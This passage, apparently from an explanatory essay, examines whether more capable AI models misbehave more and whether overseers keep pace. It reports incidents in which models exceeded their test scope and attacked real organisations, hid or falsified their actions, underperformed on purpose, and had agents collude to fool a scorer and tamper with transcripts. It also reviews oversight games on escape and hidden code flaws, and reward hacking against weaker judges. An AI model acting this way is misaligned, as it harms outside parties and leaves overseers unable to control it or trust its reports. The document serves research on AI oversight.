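The paper drew a lot of criticism, much of it about the word "incoherence". In ordinary use, an incoherent agent is one that can't hold a plan together. The paper instead measures how much of a model's error is random, regardless of how often the model errs. A superhuman system that almost never failed could therefore score close to 1 if its rare failures were random, while a broken model that gave the same wrong answer to everything would score 0. Some good strategies are also random, such as a poker player's bluffs. Critics added that AI companies are working hard to build models that can carry out long projects, which takes coherence in the ordinary sense.

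Hägele and colleagues have accepted some of this. In their revised summary, they use the term "error incoherence" and explain that the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they happen. They also describe the relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent", whereas in the paper they had written that larger and more intelligent systems are "often" more incoherent. But they have kept their main argument, which is that if a powerful model's failures are mostly variance, the wrong goals it pursues will differ between copies and from one day to the next, and that this is better than facing a system that always pursues the same wrong goal.

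The other objection is that task difficulty may explain the pattern. People and models make more random slips on harder tasks, but there is no obvious reason why a harder task should make a model more attached to a wrong goal, so the variance share would rise with difficulty almost automatically. Comparing answers to the same question was meant to deal with this, but it may not be enough. On some questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can be made to support any of them. Longer answers to those questions would vary more whichever model wrote them, so the pattern would come from the questions.

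The link between long tasks and scattered errors therefore looks solid, but its cause is still unknown. The paper is better evidence about how models get things wrong than about the attempt rate, because a wrong answer to a physics question is usually an honest mistake, and the questions about AI risk record what a model says it would do rather than what it does.

### Claude models in 2026

More direct evidence comes from the automated behaviour audit that Anthropic runs on each new Claude model. The audit has roughly 2,000 scenarios (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Anthropic publishes the results in a "system card", a long report released with the model. It released many models in 2026, so the cards form a series.

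| Model | Release in 2026 | Misaligned behaviour in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Lowest of any Claude model until then |
| Mythos 5 | June | Slightly worse than Mythos Preview, about level with Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | July | Better than Mythos 5, and the best until then |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Best until then |

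*Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the model scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, which leaves little room for improvement on that scale.

Across the series, the more capable model sometimes behaved better and sometimes worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes it as the company's most capable model at the time and reports that it did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost every cybersecurity test, but it behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 in the audit. A case three weeks later points the other way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many capability tests, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it had the best audit scores of any model to date. Opus 5.5 is also much less likely than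 other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond the limits people have set.

A single score also combines changes in different directions. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it went along with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and it was less honest under pressure. In agentic tests without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Whether a new model is "better behaved" therefore depends on how one weighs each kind of misbehaviour.

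Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls it moderately more capable than the model before it and tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment is still "low". That rating covers the overall risk of catastrophe, so it can move differently from the audit scores. Anthropic had raised it from "very low" in August because of greater uncertainty after Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

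### What the rates leave out

Anthropic also monitors how Claude behaves when its own staff use it. The company reports catching Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, the model also launched further agents with their permission checks turned off. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

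This figure counts only what the monitoring caught. In the four-factor formula, the observed rate is a × (1 − m), the attempt rate times the share of attempts that overseers notice. Suppose one model makes 100 attempts per million outputs and overseers miss 10% of them, so they see 90. Its successor makes 300 attempts and they miss 80%, so they see 60. The observed rate has fallen by a third even though the attempt rate has tripled. Nothing suggests that this happened with Mythos 5.1, but the same system card rates the model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes that as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

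The rate can also vary greatly between settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise, with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The gap between this and 0.01% is too large to ignore, although the comparison is rough because the models differ and a run consists of many outputs.

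Some critics doubt that the audit measures propensity at all. *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the Mythos Preview card, quotes one who argues that "Predicting what the examiner wants to see is a capabilities problem." On this view, Anthropic can claim new high scores on its alignment tests, but not that the model is its most aligned. *Safetywashing* makes the same argument, but this form of it is more worrying. A model that knows more about superstitions does give more truthful answers, but one that knows more about examiners may behave well only when tested. Evaluation awareness makes that a practical concern. Another worry is that AI models from the same family do much of the judging and may share the blind spots of the model they judge.

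The audit alone can't easily test the objection, because a well-behaved model and one that is very good at guessing would get the same score. Behaviour in real use helps distinguish them, and the low rate of workarounds caught there is some evidence of good behaviour.

### Cheating in AISI's tests

Anthropic's audit compares models from one company, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared models from several on cheating, a behaviour that turned up in its own work. The institute tests models' hacking skills by hiding a string of characters in a simulated computer network and asking the model to find it within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts how often models broke those rules or went outside the task to reach the answer, though nobody had prompted them to cheat.

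An AI monitor read the full record of each run, including the model's reasoning where AISI had access to it. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating found by hand. Because the monitor may still miss cases, AISI treats the rates it reports as lower bounds.

Every model cheated in some runs. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't part of the exercise, or probed the testing software for a leak. In one test, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed because AISI had built those systems securely.

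AISI found no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall with capability, as it would if greater capability by itself made models behave worse or better. AISI concludes that how developers train a model, including training meant to align it, substantially affects how often it cheats.

This result contrasts with the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues criticised, because here a safety measure does not simply follow capability. But it doesn't rule out an effect of capability. A more capable model may break the rules less because it understands them better, but it may also see more ways of breaking them, and these two effects could cancel out. The risk could also rise even if the rate of cheating stays flat, because AISI points out that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging when they work.

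### Capability or training?

Researchers could isolate the effect of capability by training models of different sizes in the same way and comparing how often they misbehave. The early studies of inverse scaling and the Qwen3 comparison in *The Hot Mess of AI* did something similar, but they mostly measured mistakes rather than misbehavior. To isolate the effect of training, researchers could train copies of a single model in different ways.

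Comparing commercial releases doesn't isolate the effect of capability. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic improved both the model's capabilities and its behaviour. The two improvements may have a common cause, or Anthropic may have become better at training models to behave. The regression in behaviour from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1 is more informative, because it shows that other differences between models can outweigh any benefit of greater capability. AISI's results across companies suggest the same.

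The effects of capability and training on misbehavior can't be completely separated, even in principle. Much of the recent growth in capability comes from reinforcement learning on long tasks, which can also teach a model that cheating is rewarded. If a developer makes a model more capable by adding training tasks with faulty scoring, the capability and the cheating come from the same change. A developer who repairs the scoring first could get the capability without the cheating. It would be misleading to credit or blame capability for either outcome.

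The falling rates in the audits probably reflect developers' efforts so far, and that progress could be lost. AISI notes that people reported cheating in leading models more than a year before its own study, which suggests that the behavior is not easy to train away. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

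### Reckless or intentional

A model can misbehave in two ways. It may pursue a goal of its own against the wishes of the people it works for, or it may pursue the task they gave it but disregard the limits they set. The second is like a builder who knocks through a supporting wall to finish on time. He has done wrong, but unlike a builder who steals from a client, he wasn't working against the client.

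In nearly all the recorded cases, the models appear to have been reckless in pursuing an assigned task rather than pursuing a goal of their own. The alignment chapter of Anthropic's Mythos Preview card opens with a section on "rare, highly-capable reckless actions". The workarounds Anthropic caught in Mythos 5.1 served the user's task and no independent goal, and its monitoring found no sandbagging or long-running deception. The models in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had been told they were in a simulation, and they continued their exercise despite signs that the computers were real.

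Mistakes and deliberate misconduct are not always easy to tell apart. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive, and when its researchers asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They may have misunderstood the rules. But in some runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then did it. Those cases involve more than carelessness, even if the model was only trying to finish the exercise.

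Reckless behaviour is also hard to classify as either bias or variance, because a model can change its actions from one step to the next while pursuing the same outcome. The models in AISI's tests sometimes tried more than one way of cheating within a single run. These attempts would look varied if scored by individual action but very consistent if scored by intended result, because they were all aimed at getting the hidden string.

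Greater capability may affect reckless and intentional misbehaviour differently. Recklessness should become rarer if models get better at judging what people would object to, though a more capable model can also find more ways around an obstacle and may try more of them before giving up. Intentional misbehaviour depends more on what goals training has produced, and low recorded rates are weaker evidence that it is rare. A model that breaks a rule to finish its task often has little reason to hide this, so the violation tends to be recorded, but a capable model with a goal of its own would have strong reason to avoid detection.

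## Why rarer failures can do more harm

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, by a significant margin and on essentially every measure it had. In the same passage of the system card, Anthropic judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Both can be true because a model can misbehave less often and still do more harm overall, like Model B in the earlier example.

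Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide. She is more careful than a novice, but her clients may be in greater danger, because people hire her for harder climbs and she can lead them to the most remote parts of the mountain. These risks can outweigh her greater care.

Anthropic gives three reasons why the same could be true of a capable model. It can do more damage when it acts on a bad goal or badly misunderstands a request, and Mythos Preview's skill at hacking makes this a particular concern. It will often use complex tools in ways that ordinary users find unintuitive, so someone glancing over its work is less likely to notice a problem. And because it usually does well, people benefit from giving it more freedom and wider permissions, which tempts them to watch it less closely. As in Greenblatt's argument, these changes raise both the miss rate and the damage.

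Checking less can undo a large improvement in a model. Suppose an older model makes 50 harmful errors in every 1,000 actions. Its user reads everything and catches 90% of the errors, so 5 get through. A newer model makes only 10, but its user has come to trust it and reads one action in ten, so about 9 errors get through. The newer model makes a fifth as many errors, yet nearly twice as many escape notice. Reading a tenth of the actions can still be reasonable when each error does little harm, because it saves nine-tenths of the reviewing time, but it is a terrible choice if a single error can be ruinous.

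Anthropic's own staff similarly used Mythos Preview more broadly as they found it more reliable than earlier models, often giving it wider permissions and interacting with it less. Anthropic describes heavy internal use for coding, generating data and other agentic work.

### What went wrong inside Anthropic

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during this internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation job, it shut down all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version posted an internal user's technical material on a public web page against that user's wishes. In a test, a simulated user told the model to try to break out of a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of the break-out on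 several public but hard-to-find websites.

Breaking out of the computer took unusual skill, but a much weaker model with the same permissions could have made the mistake of shutting down everyone's jobs. Access therefore probably contributed more to the shutdown than capability did.

In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions took an action that they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. One version came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited route, and reasoned that the answer it submitted should not be too accurate. Anthropic's automated monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts, and none by the final version. But a rate of one in a million would still mean ten cover-ups a month if there were ten million sessions a month.

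Every assessment that isolated the model's propensities ranked even these early versions as less risky than Claude Opus 4.6, the leading Claude model before them. That ranking may well have been right about propensity, but Anthropic attributes the incidents to greater capability and the new uses it made possible. Anthropic admits that it was not aware of the level of risk when it first gave the model to its staff. Its automated audit could not easily imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents occurred. Anyone who followed only the attempt rate would have expected fewer incidents that spring.

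### Incidents in the outside world

Later in 2026, developers and testers disclosed cases in which models had acted against people and organisations unconnected to the tests. These cases differ in how the models got the access they used.

Anthropic reported four incidents, all in cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

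- Opus 4.7 took a real company for the test's fictional target, which had a similar name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a real security vendor's database.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped once it recognised that they were real. When researchers reran it from various points in the record, it usually carried on.
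- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The set-up error was the main cause. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the partner's test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, and the safeguards shipped with Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. A version of Opus 4.6 was involved, so the most advanced capability wasn't necessary, though it may have affected how far a model got. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents.

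The models are still partly to blame, in that a better-aligned model would have stopped. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was dealing with real systems, it acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

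In the AISI incident, the testers had opened the internet connection on purpose, a difference that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also points out. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks, and it switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. It concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly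 avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The main cause here was deliberate access, which had become riskier as models grew more capable. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Set-up errors also contributed: in a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. But in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went beyond what it was allowed to do.

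In this case, the agent, Mythos 5, did conceal its actions, although the same model hid nothing in Anthropic's tests. When somebody publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A plausible explanation for the difference is that hiding was useful only in the open-source attack, which needed a person's approval, while the software library didn't. If so, a model's clean record in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

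*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. In other simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. So on roughly the same kind of behaviour, Anthropic's newer models have improved and OpenAI's have got worse, although the tests were not identical.

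The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July widened their own access. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to isolate them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Errors in the set-up gave them a reason and an opportunity. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and a service they shared did not keep their activity separate.

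Capability contributed more here than in the other cases. METR concludes that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, often because some of them ran experiments that helped the group but risked failing their own task. While it was active, one agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the message board. Testing any single agent would probably not have revealed most of this.

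The agents also concealed a great deal, with the aim of getting a better test score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task in the intended way, so they did extensive research on how to falsify or delete those transcripts. Investigators depend on the same transcripts, so tampering with them to fool the scorer also damages the evidence that people need afterwards.

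### The same skill finds and repairs flaws

The damage that models could do by hacking has grown quickly. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's hardest simulated network has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. By December, two OpenAI models with their safeguards off had broken into it in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

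Another measure is the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long human experts need for them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In Anthropic's simulated test, the attempt rate fell from 80% to 30%, a factor of about 2.7. If damage per incident doubled every 4.7 months, it would cancel that improvement in less than seven months. Task length is not a measure of damage, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale.

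But finding a flaw in a program is also the first step in repairing it. Anthropic worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to find and fix security flaws in one version of it. Opus 4.6 discovered many of the crashes that pointed to these flaws, but turned the flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview could do so reliably, in a test that left out some of the browser's usual protections. By then, Mozilla had fixed the flaws in the next version. The weaker model had helped the defenders before a stronger one became dangerous, and anyone who had updated their browser was safe from those particular attacks.

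Defenders won't always have such a lead. Suppose defenders need 100 days to find a flaw and attackers need 200, and installing a fix takes everyone 30 days. The flaw is closed by day 130, 70 days before attackers would find it. If both sides then get a model that makes the search ten times faster, defenders find the flaw on day 10 and attackers find it on day 20. Installing the fix still takes until day 40, so attackers have 20 days to use the flaw. The model speeds up both searches equally but makes things worse because installation doesn't speed up too.

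In this example, defenders would be safe again if they got the model 20 days before the attackers. Anthropic used roughly this reasoning when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. A head start helps only if defenders use it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after AISI's December result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

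Defensive use could also prevent some of the mistakes that led to the incidents. In July 2026, AISI described how its engineers had used leading models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. But repairs do little to prevent harm that a model can do with permissions it already has. No software update would have stopped Mythos Preview from shutting down colleagues' evaluation jobs, because it had permission to do so.

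### Access as a choice

A model can't do more damage than its skill allows, and it can't damage what it has no way to reach. As a rough approximation,

damage ≤ the smaller of (what the model is able to do, what its access lets it reach)

Suppose a model could do 100 units of damage, but its access limits it to 5. Doubling its capability leaves the limit at 5, while doubling its access raises the limit to 10. Potential damage therefore need not rise with capability, because people decide how much access to grant and could even give a more capable model less.

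Access tends to grow with capability because people give more capable models harder tasks, which often require more access. A model with no access to anything is safe but not very useful. Restricting access can also make tests less informative. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download the tools a capable human attacker would have.

Even so, some organisations do not let greater capability lead automatically to wider access. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking skill, although its scaling policy did not require this. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its tests, and staff must justify it each time. It is also adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. In October, AISI (2026) stated as a general principle that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them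 behave as expected.

Deciding on access only once, before release, may not be enough. Anthropic carried out a 24-hour alignment review before giving Mythos Preview to its staff, and the model passed, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only in the following weeks of monitored use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* therefore argues that control should rest mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and "recurrent authorization". Under recurrent authorization, a model's permissions would need regular renewal, and whoever renewed them could consider what the model had done since the last renewal.

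All of this assumes that a model stays within the access people have granted it. The Hugging Face agents did not, and a more capable model should be better at finding gaps in a boundary, though how much better depends on how well people have built it. In outside tests before its release, Mythos Preview was very good at escaping from test environments with known flaws or configuration errors. Anthropic reports that in a harder test, with an up-to-date and properly configured environment, the model found no new way out. Anthropic published that result in April, and the OpenAI models that have since broken into AISI's hardened network are considerably more capable.

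## Overseer against overseen: who gains more from added capability

Better models also make better overseers, so progress pushes the miss rate in both directions. The net effect depends on which side gains more from each improvement, which a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to measure in 2025.

### Oversight as a game

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between language models. The overseen model tries to get away with something, the overseer tries to stop it, and one of them wins. The researchers had models of different capability play both roles against one another, then scored each model separately on its skill in each role.

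The scores are Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two ratings gives each player's chance of winning:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((overseen's score − overseer's score) ÷ 400))

With equal scores, the overseer wins half the time. A lead of 100 points raises its chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. If it trails by 400 points, it wins 9% of the time.

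Engels and colleagues compared these scores with each model's general capability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. They expected skill in a role to stay flat at first, then rise, then level off as general capability increased. At the low end, a small gain makes no difference, just as a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess. Past some threshold, extra capability improves skill until there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

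The researchers tested for this pattern in a counting game where players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The weakest models all played about equally badly. Among stronger models, skill rose with capability until they found the winning strategy, then levelled off.

### The two slopes

On the rising part of the curve, each role has its own slope, which is the number of points of skill a model gains in that role for each point of general capability.

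Equal gains in general capability can strengthen or weaken oversight, depending on which side has the steeper slope. Suppose an overseer and an overseen model start with equal scores, and both then gain 200 points of general capability. If the overseer's slope is 1 and the overseen model's is 0.5, their scores rise by 200 and 100, so the overseer leads by 100 points and wins 64% of the time. If the slopes are swapped, the overseer trails by 100 points and wins 36% of the time. After four such steps, the overseer would win 91% of the time with the steeper slope and 9% with the shallower one.

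The two sides needn't advance equally:

change in the overseer's lead = (overseer's slope × overseer's gain) − (overseen's slope × overseen's gain)

If the overseer's slope is 1 and the overseen model's is 0.5, the overseer keeps the same odds even when the overseen model gains twice as much general capability. If the slopes are swapped, the overseer has to gain twice as much as the overseen model to keep its odds. Companies may check each new model with an older one. If the capability gap between the two stays constant, the overseer loses a fixed number of points, and the slopes still determine whether its odds improve or worsen over time.

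An overseer's score might level off because the overseer already uses all the available evidence, for instance if the overseen model has stopped writing out its reasoning. If the overseen model's score is still rising at that point, every further advance in AI favours evasion, even if the overseer's score was rising faster before.

### What happened in the four games

Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes in four games. One was Mafia, a party game in which five villagers, acting as the overseers, try to work out which player is secretly killing them. Models improved at both roles as their capability rose, but they improved faster as villagers.

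In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third picks the winner. More capable models were better judges, but they did no better as debaters. The design partly explains this, because one debater's gain tends to be the other's loss. The pattern appeared on three of the four sets of questions. On the fourth, the judges barely improved either.

Another game was a role play in which an AI tried to escape from a fictional company and a monitor tried to contain it. A third model, the narrator, decided what happened each month and whether the AI got out. Monitors scored higher as their capability increased, while the escaping AI's score stayed roughly constant. The team's shorter account, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that both scores rose, the monitor's more steeply. Either way the overseer gained more, but the game may have tested storytelling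 more than containment. Dr Anya Sharma, a scientist who seems to be a stock character from a chatbot site, appeared in 12% of the stories as the person the AI tried to manipulate.

The code game had the opposite result. The overseen model had to put a hidden flaw in a working program, and the overseer had to say whether the program contained one. The overseen model's slope was steep and the overseer's was nearly flat. But overseers started with a large advantage, and even the strongest overseen models beat the weakest overseers barely half the time.

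The slope was steep because more capable models produced more flaws that worked, not because they hid them better. In terms of the four factors, capability made more attempts dangerous but left the miss rate for dangerous attempts about the same. Risk still rises, because only working flaws do harm. But this kind of gain ends once nearly every flaw works, and after that a model could improve only by hiding its flaws better. The experiment found no sign of better hiding, though its models may have been too weak to show it.

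Engels and colleagues tested 14 models between February and April 2025, all of them weak by current standards. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o. The models deceived because they were prompted to, and a model that learned to deceive in training may behave differently. The hidden flaws only had to get past automatic tests and an AI overseer, and would often have been obvious to a person. The capability scores are also imperfect, because visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for answers they like, and they may like an answer for reasons other than intelligence. The four slopes are therefore poor forecasts for today's systems. The large differences between games are a more lasting result, and they make it unlikely that capability favours one side everywhere.

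### Overseers in a chain

A weak overseer might still be able to supervise a much stronger system by working up to it in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly more capable one. If that model passes, it becomes trusted and checks the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

An oversight chain works only if every link holds, so its chance of success is the product of the links' chances. If each link holds 90% of the time, a chain of two works 81% of the time and a chain of ten works 35% of the time. But adding links makes each capability gap smaller, which makes each check easier.

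Suppose both slopes are 1, neither role has an advantage when the players are equally capable, and the target is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. Checking the target directly then works 9% of the time. Adding one model halfway between them lowers the success rate to 6%, because both links must hold and each, spanning 200 points, holds only 24% of the time.

If an overseer instead has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable system, a direct check works 50% of the time. With two links, each link works 76% of the time and the whole chain 58%. With four links, each link works 85% of the time but the whole chain only 52%, so a chain can be too long even when the game favours the overseer. When the overseer's advantage is very large, the best length is roughly one link for every 174 points of capability gap.

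Engels and colleagues used the slopes from their experiments and the best number of links for each game to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap. On Chatbot Arena, a gap that size means visitors would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

| Game | Side with the steeper slope | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
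| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | Overseen | 10.0% |
| Escape role play | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is by far the highest, but it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

The overseer gained more from added capability in three of the four games and still did badly. In the escape game, the overseen side gained little or nothing from capability, so the 400-point gap can't explain most of the failure. The monitors must have started from a losing position. Even an overseer that improves steeply with capability may start so far behind that the improvement comes too late.

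Success falls further at larger gaps. The team's shorter account puts it close to zero at around 1,000 points, although in debate it can't fall far below the 50% that guessing gives. But these estimates reach well beyond the data. The models in the study had ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of only 274 points, so even the 400-point figures assume that the straight lines continue past the last measurement. The calculation also assumes that errors at different links are independent, and Engels and colleagues warn that errors at one link may make errors at the next more or less likely.

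They add that the danger accumulates if companies repeat the process for each new generation of models. If each round has a 10% chance of failing and a failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control drops below half after seven rounds.

### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A person may be unable to find the error in a clever argument, but an equally clever opponent can find it and point it out. If that works, greater capability helps the overseer, because each debater becomes better at exposing the other's errors.

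An experiment by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, strongly supported this idea. The researchers asked judges questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 60% correctly alone, 78% with a single adviser assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% with two debaters. Model judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% in the same three conditions.

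Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive. This raised the judge's accuracy when two models debated, but lowered it when a single model advised the judge. Greater persuasiveness therefore helped oversight only when an equally persuasive model argued the other side.

Their judges hadn't seen the stories, however, so debate may have helped mainly by giving them quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine kinds of task, including mathematics and logic problems for which the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine, but on the tasks where the judge had the same information, it gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Stronger debaters did make judges more accurate, though the effect was smaller than in earlier work. When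 the single adviser could choose its own side, it convinced the judge equally often whether it was right or wrong. Training a model on that judge's verdicts would risk reinforcing wrong answers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to right and wrong answers. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference.

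The pairings that succeeded were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In one failed pairing, judges working without a critic checked the answer for themselves in at least two-thirds of the correct verdicts that researchers reviewed. With a stronger model as critic, they did so in less than a third.

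There were only five pairings, and the three successful ones also involved the most capable models, so the cause could be general capability. Either way, an overseer seems to need some minimum skill before it can use a stronger helper, like the flat start of the curve in the counting game. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2022 finding that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. A developer who uses the larger model as both writer and critic gets both effects.

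People may make better judges of debates than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose obscure scientific topics and made sure that about half the judges began with a false belief about them. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. A single adviser didn't help them. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% in one version of the test, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that fall may be due to chance. The improvement among people is encouraging, but there were only two answers to choose from, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

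Debate also depends on the truth being easier to argue for than a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this will last. Language models tried to persuade people of true and false claims, and when people were unsure to begin with, the models persuaded them of both about equally well. Truth had a smaller advantage with AI persuaders than with human ones, and the researchers suggest it might shrink further as models become more persuasive. These conversations had no opponent, so they resemble the lone-adviser case more than a debate.

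### Training against a weaker judge

Most of these experiments tested models not trained to win debates. This matters because a model trained against an overseer has many chances to learn the overseer's weaknesses.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its solutions. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI supplies the score.) The judge never changed, but the model in training soon overtook it. Without a critic, the model's scores rose while its accuracy eventually fell, because it had learned to get high scores for wrong answers. The judge's written reviews also shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

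Next, the researchers trained the model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, and it didn't decline afterwards. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model learned to fool it faster, but an extra round of debate made up for some of the difference. A stronger model can therefore help make its overseer more capable.

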